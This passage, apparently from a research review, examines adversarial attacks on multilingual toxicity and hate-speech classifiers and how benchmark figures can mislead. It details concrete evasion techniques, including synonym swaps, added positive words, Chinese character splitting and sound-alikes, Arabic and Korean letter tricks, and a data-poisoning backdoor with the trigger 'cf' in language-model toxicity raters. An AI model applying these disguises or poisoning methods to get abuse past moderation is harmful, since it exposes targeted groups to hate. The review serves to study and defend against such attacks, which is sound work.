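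- **Part-of-speech taggers.** These prevent the attack from, say, replacing a noun with a verb. Only 45 of the 70 languages had one readily available, so Lent dropped the check.
- **Sentence encoders.** These help the English version choose the replacement that best preserves the meaning of the whole text. Lent's version accepted the first one that changed the classifier's answer.

For comparison, Lent also translated each text into Zulu and back, and gave the result to the classifier. An earlier jailbreak study had used Zulu, which isn't closely related to any of the languages tested.

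The monolingual models came from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on 5 MB to 1 GB of text in a single language. The multilingual ones were mBERT, two sizes of XLM-R, and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. Lent trained a separate classifier for each language even with the multilingual models, so none of them depended on zero-shot transfer. The attacks used only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, an average of 134 per classifier.

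The table shows results on the Wikimedia sentences for the 45 languages that all the models covered. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much data and how many tools a language has. Ranges cover the averages for these three groups.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success: low | Medium | High | Translation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 35–42% | 84% | 90% | 77% | 33–37% |
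| Goldfish, 1 GB | 86–89% | 50% | 45% | 34% | 12–17% |
| mBERT | 78–86% | 57% | 50% | 45% | 14–34% |
| XLM-R base | 85–89% | 44% | 41% | 29% | 11–15% |
| XLM-R large | 88–89% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 11–15% |
| Glot500 | 75–80% | 42% | 45% | 33% | 11–14% |

The attack method still worked without its tools. Even against the most robust model in the table, it changed the classification of at least a quarter of the texts in each group. On the Bible verses, average success rates ranged from 52% to 85%.

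The synonym attack usually succeeded two to four times as often as translation. Lent concludes that tests based only on translation may underestimate the danger. That seems right, but the comparison favours the synonym attack because it tries many versions of a text until one works, while translation gets a single attempt.

The smallest monolingual models were by far the easiest to fool, but they were also wrong on most clean texts, so many of their correct answers may have been close to guesses. The largest Goldfish models are a better comparison because they were about as accurate as XLM-R large on the Wikimedia sentences. The attack still succeeded 8 to 11 percentage points more often against them than against XLM-R large. XLM-R large is more than four times their size, and Lent concludes that size and multilingual training both improve robustness.

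The evidence that multilingual training alone helps is weaker. On the Bible verses, the attack succeeded less often against Glot500 (52–58%) than against XLM-R large (58–64%), although Glot500 is smaller. But Glot500 was about 10 points less accurate on clean verses, so its success rates cover fewer and perhaps easier verses. Lent also tested three models trained on 4 to 26 related languages, and they weren't consistently harder to fool than monolingual models of similar size.

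It is also unclear whether languages with fewer resources are more vulnerable. On the Wikimedia sentences, success rates were generally higher for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, but on the Bible verses they were usually highest for medium-resource languages. The low-resource group had only eight entries, two of them for Norwegian, so it doesn't represent the world's low-resource languages very well.

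Speakers of eight languages each compared ten altered texts with the originals. They judged that 75 of the 80 kept their topic, but only 29 were both fluent and grammatical, and only 29 contained nothing but synonym changes. Others had typos, wrong word endings, stray characters or antonyms, so some of the attack's success came from noise.

An attack can also preserve a text's topic much more easily than an insult. If "muppet" becomes "puppet" in a comment about television, the topic is still television but the insult is gone. About a quarter of TextFooler's texts in *HateBench* lost their hateful meaning, but only 6% of the texts in Lent's experiment lost their topic. The experiment is good evidence that attackers can rebuild the method in many languages, but its success rates can't be applied to toxicity classifiers.

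### Added words and generated paraphrases

Two older studies also tested attack methods outside English. Their models are now dated, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) attacked toxicity classifiers by adding up to nine positive words to a hostile message, much as Gröndahl and colleagues had added "love". The method is easy to rebuild because it needs only a short list of words, which native speakers translated. Berezin and colleagues report that it worked in seven languages besides English: Russian, German, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

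Their full results cover eleven non-English models. With nine added words, nine of the models scored the message below 0.5, the threshold for toxicity. The Vietnamese model's score fell from 0.996 to 0.008 after one added word. The French model's score was below 0.5 with seven and eight added words but rose to 0.511 with nine, and the Turkish model's score never fell below 0.622.

Berezin and colleagues tested each model on only one short phrase, "I hate you" or a slightly longer version, so the study can't give a success rate for any language. Added text can also easily outweigh a phrase that short. When they attacked a dataset of English comments, adding 50 words lowered the classifier's F1 score for toxic comments only from 0.80 to 0.79, while adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44. Perspective's score fell only slightly, from 0.90 after one added word to 0.85 after sixteen.

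Positive words in one language can evidently lower a multilingual classifier's toxicity score for an insult in another. A version of the classifier Detoxify gave the English insult a score of 0.97, but adding nine positive words in Spanish, Russian or Turkish lowered the score to between 0.37 and 0.46.

In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024), Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues trained a language model to paraphrase texts so that a classifier would misclassify them. The classifier was a small multilingual BERT model that labelled sentiment, not toxicity. They tested the attack on product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and on tweets in those languages and Arabic. The attack was white-box because they used the classifier's weights to train the paraphraser.

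Training penalized the paraphraser for changing the meaning or drifting into another language. Without the language check, it turned the German review "Super, hilft schnell" ("Great, helps quickly") into a phrase ending in the Spanish word "ayuda". Roth and colleagues also adapted two English word-level attacks by giving them multilingual components. The paraphraser did much better than these attacks when each could query the classifier only a few times, but at least one of them often did better than the paraphraser with 500 or more queries.

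Results were fairly similar across languages except in Arabic, where every attack was less effective. This doesn't show that the classifier was more robust in Arabic, because a weak attack can make a classifier look robust, just as a low score on unaltered text can. The models that generated the changes had seen relatively little Arabic, and Roth and colleagues suggest that the language's complex word forms may need specialised attacks.

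Some of the reported successes aren't real, because the attack changed the meaning of the text. In one French review, the reviewer complained that a new battery was hardly better than the old one. The paraphraser changed this to say that the new battery was much better, and the classifier correctly labelled it positive. Roth and colleagues used automatic measures to filter out changes of meaning, but this example passed.

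### Attacks that don't need rebuilding

Some attacks work across languages because the attacker doesn't have to adapt them to the target language's spelling. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, and can then add the same trigger to text in any language.

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, tested transfer between languages in three language models trained to rate toxicity. They added the rare string "cf" to some training texts in one language and changed those texts' labels from neutral to toxic, altering 3.3% of the data. They then added "cf" to texts in six languages and counted how often each model wrongly labelled them toxic. This measures false alarms rather than evasion.

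The backdoor transferred strongly between languages in only one of the three models, Gemma. Beniwal and colleagues give average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya, but these include tests in the poisoned language. Without those tests, the averages are about 66%, 11% and 1%. Transfer also depended on which language was poisoned. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked on 92.6% of Hindi texts, while one planted in Hindi worked on only 0.4% of English texts.

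Image attacks can also transfer between languages, since the image stays the same whatever language the user writes in. Malik and colleagues used the weights of PALO and PARROT to find tiny pixel changes that spoiled the models' captions in one language. The altered images also led to worse captions in other languages. For example, images altered to spoil Bengali captions also spoiled English and French ones. But images altered using English did the most damage to English captions, and those altered using languages with less training data generally did less.

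## How writing systems shape character attacks

An attacker can swap two letters in the English word "stupid" or the Spanish "idiota" because both are written in the Latin alphabet. The Chinese word 笨蛋 (bèndàn, "idiot") is written with two characters, each standing for a whole syllable. Reversing them is more like turning "blockhead" into "headblock" than like making a typing error, so attackers have to find different changes in such scripts.

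HateCheck, the test suite that Luz de Araujo and Roth used to train BERT, shows how few character changes carry over directly between writing systems. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has five spelling tests for English: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, extra spaces between letters, and digits in place of letters. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. It kept all five tests in the eight languages whose test cases are written in Latin letters. In Arabic it kept only the extra spaces and added four new tests, and in Mandarin it replaced all five with three new ones.

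### What an attacker can change in each script

Most words written in the Latin alphabet have more letters than readers need. People can still recognize "muppet" when it is written as "mupet" or "mupp3t", though not as "uet". Attackers can also drop accents. A French reader hardly notices "debile" in place of "débile" ("moronic"), but computers store "e" and "é" as different characters.

Arabic letters join to their neighbours, and many have four shapes depending on their position in the word. Everyday text also leaves out short vowels, so each remaining letter matters more than in English. The word غبي (ghabī, "stupid") has only three letters. Swapping the last two gives غيب (ghayb), an ordinary word for "the unseen", and few readers would guess the writer meant an insult.

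Other changes to Arabic do little harm to readability. A writer can stretch the line that joins two letters (غبــي) by inserting a special character, or add the optional marks for short vowels. Neither has a close English counterpart. Spaces between letters force them into their stand-alone shapes, which look odd but are still legible. Removing the dots makes a word harder to read, because the same basic shape can be "b", "t" or "th" depending on its dots. Readers then need context, and there is little of it when the insult is a single word. Many people also type Arabic in a chat spelling that uses Latin letters and digits, such as "3arabi" for "Arabic", where the 3 stands for an Arabic letter that looks like a reversed 3.

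Chinese characters often contain smaller components, which a writer can set side by side as separate characters. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The result stays readable if the pieces resemble the original, but splitting every character in a phrase can make it very hard to read. Deleting a character does more damage than deleting a letter, because it removes a whole syllable and usually part of the meaning. For example, deleting the first character of 笨蛋 ("idiot") leaves the word for "egg".

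Substituting characters by sound gives attackers more options. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables if tones are ignored, so many characters sound alike. Replacing 笨 ("stupid") with 苯 ("benzene") changes only the tone, and readers can recover the insult by saying it aloud. They can also read "ben dan" ("idiot") in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, although a single Pinyin syllable is often ambiguous.

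Korean groups its letters into square blocks, one per syllable. The word 바보 (babo, "fool") has four letters in two blocks. Computers usually store each block as one of 11,172 Unicode characters, so changing one letter produces a different character. Readers can still understand ㅂㅏㅂㅗ, which puts the letters in a row, and 밥오, which moves the second "b" into the first block and sounds the same when read aloud. Shortening the word to ㅂㅂ makes it unrecognizable, because Koreans also use those letters for "bye-bye". One of Unicode's standard conversions turns ㅂㅏㅂㅗ back into 바보, but it can't return a final consonant to its block and doesn't change 밥오.

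In Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, a consonant letter includes a short "a" unless the writer attaches a sign for another vowel. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) disguises नफरत (nafrat, "hatred") by swapping two consonants (नरफत), adding spaces (न फ र त) or replacing र with the similar-looking digit 2. Readers can probably recover all three. Nafrat has no vowel signs, so the swap moves only consonants. In किताब (kitāb, "book"), swapping the first two stored characters leaves a vowel sign with no consonant to attach to, and most software draws a dotted circle where the consonant should be.

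Many people also type Hindi in Latin letters, and the character attacks used on English work there too. Romanized Hindi has no official spelling, so "nafarat" may be a disguise, a typo or the writer's usual spelling.

### When over-flagging looks like robustness

*Multilingual HateCheck* contains 36,582 short test cases in ten languages, about 70% of them hateful. Native speakers experienced in hate speech research wrote the sentences, mostly as templates that a program filled with the names of different groups. Röttger and colleagues used the suite to test a version of XLM-R with extra training on 198 million tweets. They had fine-tuned this model on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so it had no labelled examples in the other seven languages. The model is several years old, but its results are still a useful example of how such figures can mislead.

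When spaces were added between letters, the model detected 58.0% of hateful sentences in Polish and 89.7% in Hindi. It detected 60.9% in Arabic written in chat spelling. In Chinese, it detected 76.5% with Pinyin spellings and 89.3% with sound-alike characters. The difference between Polish and Hindi doesn't necessarily mean that extra spaces are a serious problem in Polish and hardly matter in Hindi.

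All the suite's Hindi is in Latin letters, so the Hindi figure doesn't measure how well the model handles Devanagari. More seriously, every spelling test contains only hateful sentences, as in the English suite, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The suite's other tests show how often the model flagged harmless text. The table covers eight of the nine languages that have the extra-spaces test.

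| Language | Hateful with extra spaces: caught | Plain statements of hatred: caught | Quotations that denounce hate: correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 89.7% | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| French | 86.8% | 82.1% | 22.8% |
| German | 85.8% | 82.9% | 31.6% |
| Portuguese | 83.2% | 83.6% | 22.4% |
| Italian | 77.0% | 75.0% | 37.9% |
| Arabic | 65.8% | 82.9% | 10.3% |
| Dutch | 61.2% | 80.0% | 47.6% |
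| Polish | 58.0% | 67.9% | 61.4% |

In Hindi, the model wrongly flagged 83% of the quotations that denounced hate and about half of the neutral sentences that mentioned a protected group. In Polish, it flagged 11% of such neutral sentences. Apart from Arabic, the languages in which the model caught the most hate written with added spaces were largely those in which it flagged the most quotations. Averaging the first and last columns gives about 53% for Hindi and 60% for Polish, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore did better in Polish by this measure, which is rough because the quotations had ordinary spelling.

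The model also detected more Hindi hate speech when the text had extra spaces. This may be because the two tests use different sentences. The model may also have treated odd spacing as a sign of hate, as BERT did in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment.

Arabic is the exception. The model flagged nearly all the Arabic quotations, but it caught noticeably less hate written with extra spaces or in chat spelling than hate in plain statements. Over-flagging would have raised the detection rates for the altered text, so the drop suggests that the changes helped hate evade the model.

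Das and colleagues provide the missing evidence that letter swaps can work against classifiers in Devanagari, as they can in Latin script. They tested two classifiers built on mBERT and, in December 2021, Perspective. Perspective caught 71.2% of plain statements of hatred but only 43.5% of those with swapped letters. Each test had 170 cases, and the two shared at least one sentence pattern. Perspective also correctly left 96.7% of neutral sentences about the same groups unflagged, so indiscriminate flagging explains little of its scores.

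One of the mBERT classifiers appeared perfectly robust to swapped letters because it caught 73.5% of hateful statements with and without them. However, it also flagged 85% of quotations that denounced hate and 74% of neutral sentences.

Changing the script reduced detection more than misspelling the words did. The same mBERT classifier caught none of the 310 hateful sentences in Latin-letter Hindi, and Perspective caught 25.5%. The other mBERT classifier caught 59.0% of them, but only 1.1% of hateful English sentences written in Devanagari. Someone who types Hindi in Latin letters may not be trying to evade detection, so moderators can't treat the choice of script itself as suspicious.

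### Taking Chinese characters apart

A fairer test of a character attack uses the same texts before and after the change, and includes harmless texts as well as harmful ones. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does both with 980 Chinese texts from three earlier datasets. It changes characters either by splitting them into components, such as 加 into 力口, or by replacing them with look-alikes from other scripts, such as 加 with the Japanese characters カロ.

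One study tested 12 language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to label each text as hostile to a group, otherwise abusive, harmless or too unclear to judge. All 12 received the texts as ordinary characters, and ten also received them as images. This produced 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's label for an original text with its label for an altered version under the same conditions.

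Altering the characters raised the models' miss rate for harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate for other texts by 4.7 points. Both rates increased, so the changes made the texts harder to classify. If the models had only become less likely to flag texts, false alarms would have fallen.

The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original texts. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because some wrong answers became right. The results for the four labels imply that the models were right about 50% of the time on the original texts, so they lost about 12 points and gained back 7. Many of the changed decisions were therefore probably borderline. The labels were also difficult. Before the annotators settled their differences, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

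Two annotators each looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99.13% of the time. This is good evidence that the individual characters were readable, which is partly because Wang and colleagues had already removed unrecognisable forms. It doesn't show how easily people can read a whole comment full of altered characters. The separate percentages for split characters and look-alikes from other scripts also imply that only about 30 of the 572 were look-alikes, so the result is mostly about split characters.

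### Altering key words or the background

Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which characters an attacker changes. Annotators marked the key words that determined each text's label, such as an insult or the name of a group. The researchers then altered only the key words, only the rest of the text, or both. They chose texts with similar numbers of alterable characters in the two parts, and equal numbers in a stricter set of 157 texts, so that key words would not seem more important only because more of their characters had changed.

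| Characters altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the key words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the background. The difference shrank only slightly after adjusting for the share of characters changed. An attacker can therefore get much of the effect of altering the whole text by disguising only the insult, as in the muppet example.

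When both the insult and its context were altered, the rate of missed harmful texts rose by 12.5 points, more than the two separate effects added together. The overall rise was 6.1 points across three groups of equal size, so the rises in the other two groups must have averaged about 3 points. The combined effect may be larger because a model can use readable context to work out a disguised insult, but loses that help when the context is disguised too.

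Models differed far more than these averages suggest. The next table shows results for the stricter set when both parts of the text were altered and the models had no warning about disguises.

| Model | Correct decisions kept: split characters | Correct decisions kept: look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
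| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Splitting characters hardly affected Gemini, while Intern-S1-Pro lost nearly half of its correct decisions, so not all current models are vulnerable to these changes. But the test used a fixed set of alterations, and an attacker who searched for new ones might do better even against Gemini.

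When models received text, look-alikes were harder for them than split characters. Averaged over all the models and all three kinds of alteration, the models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions with look-alikes and 83.6% with split characters. With images, they kept 80.7% with look-alikes and 78.1% with split characters. This reversal makes sense because カ and 力 look nearly the same in a picture. However, only ten of the models were tested with images, and a model can also misread a picture.

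Warning the models that a text might contain disguised characters helped only a little. With text input, the share of correct decisions they kept rose by 1.0 percentage point for split characters and 1.4 points for look-alikes.

### Chinese words that sound alike

Sound-alike attacks replace whole characters with others that are pronounced the same way. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured their effect on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with sound-alikes, or replaced words with emoji at the same rate. The researchers chose 30% because higher rates made the sentences hard to understand and lower rates disrupted them too little.

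The best model tested, GPT-4o with instructions in Chinese, had a macro F1 of 0.796 on the original sentences, 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emoji. With instructions in English, emoji lowered the score much more, from 0.764 to 0.621. A word list caught almost nothing after the sound-alike swaps.

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, objected that programs produce simpler swaps than real users do. They collected 500 comments from the Chinese social network RedNote whose writers had used sound-based spellings themselves. Half were offensive. The rest contained inoffensive wordplay or typos, so a model that flagged every odd spelling would do badly.

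The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.672. It caught 136 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 inoffensive ones. The collection has no undisguised versions of the comments, so these figures don't measure how much the disguises lowered the model's score. Some comments might have been hard to judge in any spelling. The models Guo and colleagues used are now old, but newer moderators still missed many disguised Chinese posts in *EvoHarmBench*.

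Chinese writers can hide an insult in an ordinary sentence by using words that sound like the insulting ones. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it says that an idiot has gone crazy. The word for "building", dàshà, sounds close to dà shǎ ("big fool"), and the words for "wind" and "crazy" sound identical. Misspelling an English insult usually produces a word that doesn't exist, which looks suspicious, whereas this comment contains only real words. GPT-4o explained step by step that it was a harmless description. Guo and colleagues found that asking for such reasoning lowered the F1 score of all five models they tried it on, perhaps because the models reasoned about the literal meaning.

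Disguises that used other Chinese characters were the hardest to catch. One large model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 0.574 on them and 0.891 on comments with Latin spellings. This seems to contradict *Multilingual HateCheck*, where the model tested caught more hate written with sound-alike characters than in Pinyin. But the sentences in that suite usually name their target and state the hatred openly, so replacing one character leaves many clues. The two studies also tested different models, and the suite's Chinese spelling tests have no harmless sentences.

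Converting text to Pinyin makes exact sound-alikes identical, which probably helps capable models a little. Xiao and colleagues concluded that adding Pinyin made models worse, although it raised GPT-4o's score on sound-alikes from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions. Guo and colleagues found a larger gain on real comments, where GPT-4o caught 125 offensive comments instead of 109 and made 9 false alarms instead of 6. Pinyin also discards information, since harmless words can sound like insults.

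### Southeast Asian languages

Researchers have done little testing on most other scripts. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the sentences, and local experts chose the groups they mention. The strongest model, o3, had F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian, out of 100. Models in general had the most trouble with sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it.

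The suite has 22 tests in each of these languages but no spelling tests, which Ng and colleagues left out to simplify translation. Its high scores therefore don't measure how well classifiers handle disguised text. This gap is serious because attackers can alter Thai and Vietnamese text in ways that English doesn't allow. Thai places some vowel signs and tone marks above or below the consonants. Vietnamese uses Latin letters with added marks for vowels and tones, which people often leave out in casual messages. Readers can usually restore the marks from context, but a single word without them may have several meanings.

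Ng and colleagues also used an earlier companion suite for Singapore, which does have spelling tests in Mandarin and Singlish, a local form of English. After fine-tuning on hate speech data, seven of nine models got worse overall in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training data may have lacked disguises like those in the tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the nine improved in Singlish, which also has spelling tests.

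### What the scripts share

Some character attacks, such as look-alike characters, extra spaces and emoji, work in many scripts because they exploit how computers store and display text. Attacks that exploit spelling or sound have to be worked out for each script, and often for each language.

Attacks using invisible characters are the most widely shared across writing systems, but a normaliser can't simply delete these characters in every language, because some have legitimate uses. Persian uses one within many ordinary words to stop letters from joining, and in Devanagari they can control how consonants combine.

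Adding spaces also works in several scripts, though in Arabic it changes the shapes of the letters too. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so attacks that remove those spaces don't apply to it.

Look-alike substitutions depend on which similar characters are available. Readers rarely notice a Cyrillic letter in a Latin word, but Chinese look-alikes often replace only part of a character, as カ replaces 力 when 加 is written as カロ, and readers can usually see the change. A list of Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes does not help with Chinese.

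The way emoji disguise words depends on the language, even though everyone has the same set of emoji. A snake emoji can stand for "snake" in any language, but many Chinese disguises use the sound of the emoji's name. For example, Xiao and colleagues' program replaced a swear word with a plant emoji because the word sounds like "grass" in Mandarin, a connection an English reader would miss.

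## How far toxicity detection itself carries between languages

A classifier's score on disguised Bengali means little without its score on ordinary Bengali, because a classifier that misses abuse or flags too much can appear robust. Accuracy on ordinary text therefore has to be measured first, and it is often far lower on real traffic than in published tests.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, all posted on 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using the same guidelines in every language. They scored classifiers by average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. The best score in each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

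Across all the models and places, mean average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck sentences. Part of that difference arises because the datasets contain different shares of hateful texts, and random guessing has an average precision equal to that share. The share is about 70% in HateCheck and was under 2% on Twitter that day.

Perspective did not score especially well on English tweets, at 10.1%, compared with 10.2% on Arabic and 37.7% on French. Scores also varied within English. The best classifier reached 42.9% on tweets from India and 12.3% on tweets from the United States, though hate was also unusually common in the Indian sample. The samples averaged only about 140 hateful tweets each, so small differences could be due to chance.

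### A grid of 14 languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, measured how well hate speech detection transfers between specific pairs of languages. They trained 14 copies of the language model LLaMA-3-8B to detect hate speech, each in a different language, and tested every copy in all 14 languages. Where they had enough data, they trained on about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 non-hateful texts per language, so that English wouldn't score higher just because it has more data. Some languages had far fewer texts, and Persian had only about 1,000 hateful ones.

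The table shows part of the grid, in macro F1 out of 100. For comparison, the last two columns give the scores of the copy trained on the test language and of LLaMA's chat version, which received instructions but no hate speech training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Trained on the test language | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 96 | 96 | 82 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 | 76 |
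| English | Spanish | 74 | 90 | 79 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 | 74 |
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 | 70 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 | 45 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 | 74 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 | 72 |

The model scored 16 to 21 points lower when trained in English than when trained in French, Spanish or German. Overall, English training did no better than giving the chat version instructions. But Urdu training worked as well on Hindi as Hindi training did.

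The two lowest scores are worse than chance. Half the texts in the German and Arabic tests are hateful, so random labels would score about 50 and giving every text the same label would score about 33. The Bengali and Chinese copies therefore probably gave most texts the same label, though the F1 score doesn't show whether that label was "hateful" or "harmless".

Despite these scores, the underlying model may be able to recognise hate in German and Arabic, since the chat version scored 74 and 72. Training on a distant language may have damaged an ability the model already had.

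The datasets also differ in where their texts come from and how they were originally labelled. The Arabic texts are tweets from 2016 to 2018, the Persian texts are tweets from 2020 to 2022, and the Chinese texts come from elsewhere on the web. Bokaei and colleagues reduced all the labels to "hate" or "not hate". They found similar patterns with two smaller models from Google's Gemma family, so the patterns are unlikely to be specific to LLaMA, but they could still come from the datasets.

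Training one model on all 14 languages together helped some languages and harmed others. With unequal amounts of data, English, French, Spanish and German gained 2 to 5 points, while Persian and Malay lost 16 each. With equal amounts, Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15. The equal sample used 1,000 hateful Persian texts, almost all there were, so the model saw nearly the same Persian data as the copy trained only on Persian. The texts in other languages must therefore have caused most of the Persian loss.

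Bokaei and colleagues did better by training on groups of languages that had transferred well to each other, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali. They report an average gain of 5.62 points in the text, but the gains in their results table range from 0 to 6 and average about 3. They chose the groups using scores on the same test sets, which probably inflates the gains.

A further check tested each language on a model trained only on the other languages in its group, and the results are hard to believe. A model trained on English, Spanish and French scored 93 on German, compared with 69 after training on English alone and 90 after training on German. The tables for this check also give different baselines for Hindi and Bengali than the main results do, so the check adds little support.

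### Slurs and taboo expressions

One explanation for weak transfer is that offensive words often have no equivalent in the training language. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested this with mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets about immigrants and women. mBERT is now old, but the experiment still shows how a classifier can go wrong.

| Target of the hate | Trained on | Macro F1 on Italian | Macro F1 on Spanish |
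|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | English | 0.590 | 0.633 |
| Immigrants | The test language | 0.777 | 0.630 |
| Women | English | 0.449 | 0.546 |
| Women | The test language | 0.808 | 0.839 |

For hate against immigrants, English training worked as well on Spanish as Spanish training did. For hate against women, it did much worse on both Spanish and Italian. Nozza traced much of this loss to swearing. Italians use certain phrases containing crude words for women much as English speakers use "damn it". A model that hasn't seen this usage treats the words as insults to women. Of 294 Italian test tweets with such a phrase, a model trained without Italian classified 9 correctly, while the Italian-trained model classified 291.

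When Nozza removed these expressions from the data, the English-to-Italian score rose from 0.449 to 0.662, which closed more than half of the gap. Adding 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to English and Spanish data had a similar effect, raising the score on Italian from 0.440 to 0.660.

However, the test sets exaggerate the problem. Researchers had collected many of the tweets by searching for keywords, and 78% of the Spanish ones contained the same crude word, which would be far less common in ordinary traffic. Pelicon, Shekhar and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Content Filtering*, finding that English-trained models generalised well to other languages, though not as well as models trained on those languages.

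Most of the errors on Italian swearing were false alarms, so a classifier like this could also seem more robust than it is.

### Definitions and cultural reference

Definitions of hate also differ between datasets. In Bokaei and colleagues' collection, the Urdu definition includes profanity and vulgar insults, the Persian one covers attacks on political beliefs and appearance, and the Turkish one focuses on threats and incitement. A model trained on the Urdu labels could apply the Urdu definition correctly and still make errors on a Turkish test.

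Transfer can still work when definitions differ. Urdu was one of the best training languages for Hindi and Bengali, even though the definition used for the Urdu data was broad. Bokaei and colleagues suggest this is because the Urdu texts contain many open slurs and direct attacks, which are easy to learn.

Even with one definition and the same guidelines for all annotators, classifiers did poorly in Tonneau and colleagues' study, partly because they confused merely offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Flagging an offensive tweet such as "stop spewing rubbish, fool" is an error for a hate speech detector but not for a general toxicity classifier, so poor performance on hate speech doesn't necessarily mean poor performance on toxicity.

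Cultural references are a separate difficulty, because a reader may need to know a country's politics or history to recognise an insult. For *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, Lee, Jung and Oh (2023) translated Korean, English and Arabic test sets into the other two languages and ran classifiers trained in each. The Korean classifier missed 32% of the Korean hate speech. After translation, the English classifier missed 76% of it and the Arabic one 91%. One Korean post told women who wanted equality to accept conscription too. Korean annotators had labelled it hateful, but the English classifier did not flag it.

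Culture is only one possible reason for those misses, and poor translation is another. Lee and colleagues removed the texts that seemed to translate worst, but in a sample of the rest, only about 70% properly conveyed the original meaning. The Arabic classifier may also have learned to flag very little of anything, if its training data was like its test set, where only about 11% of the texts were hateful. Its false alarm rate of only 2% on the translated texts fits this explanation. It also caught none of the hate against LGBTQ+ people, probably because its training data contained no examples of it, so adding some might help.

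Bokaei and colleagues also looked at individual errors. A Spanish-trained model detected open insults in Chinese but missed a post that used a story about a Tang dynasty emperor to belittle women. A Korean-trained model did better on such posts. They offer shared culture only as a hypothesis for this difference, because they selected the examples by hand and didn't measure cultural similarity.

### Distance between languages

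Related languages share words and grammar, which should help a model apply what it learned in one language to another. Bokaei and colleagues compared the 182 scores between different languages with three properties of each language pair. Linguistic similarity, measured from a database of language features such as word order, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap between the years when the texts were collected and −0.19 for the difference in dataset size.

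Linguistic similarity was therefore the strongest predictor measured, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Its effect is also hard to separate from other factors. English, French, Spanish and German are fairly similar, but their texts also came from one earlier collection covering the same years. Indonesian and Persian belong to different language families, yet training on Indonesian gave a score of 79 on Persian.

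A cleaner test keeps the messages the same and changes only the language. For *XHATE-999*, Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020) had people translate 999 English messages into German, Russian, Croatian, Albanian and Turkish. The translators could alter an insult to keep the message equally abusive. The researchers left out messages that required very local knowledge, which removed much of the cultural difficulty.

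Glavaš and colleagues trained XLM-R on English alone. On social media posts, its best F1 score was 76.0 in English, and it scored between 71.2 and 75.8 in the other languages. On Wikipedia comments, it scored 89.2 in English, 83.2 in German and 66.1 in Turkish. How much the score fell outside English thus depended heavily on the kind of text. Glavaš and colleagues think it fell further on the Wikipedia comments because these were longer and relied more on English idioms.

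They also found that when the model classified a message correctly in English but not in translation, the error was missed abuse in 90% of cases. The misses included idioms such as "bird brain" and deliberately misspelt insults such as "id1ot". Some "clean" test sets therefore already contain disguised insults, so a low score on them may partly reflect the weakness that an attack is supposed to measure.

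### Uneven training data

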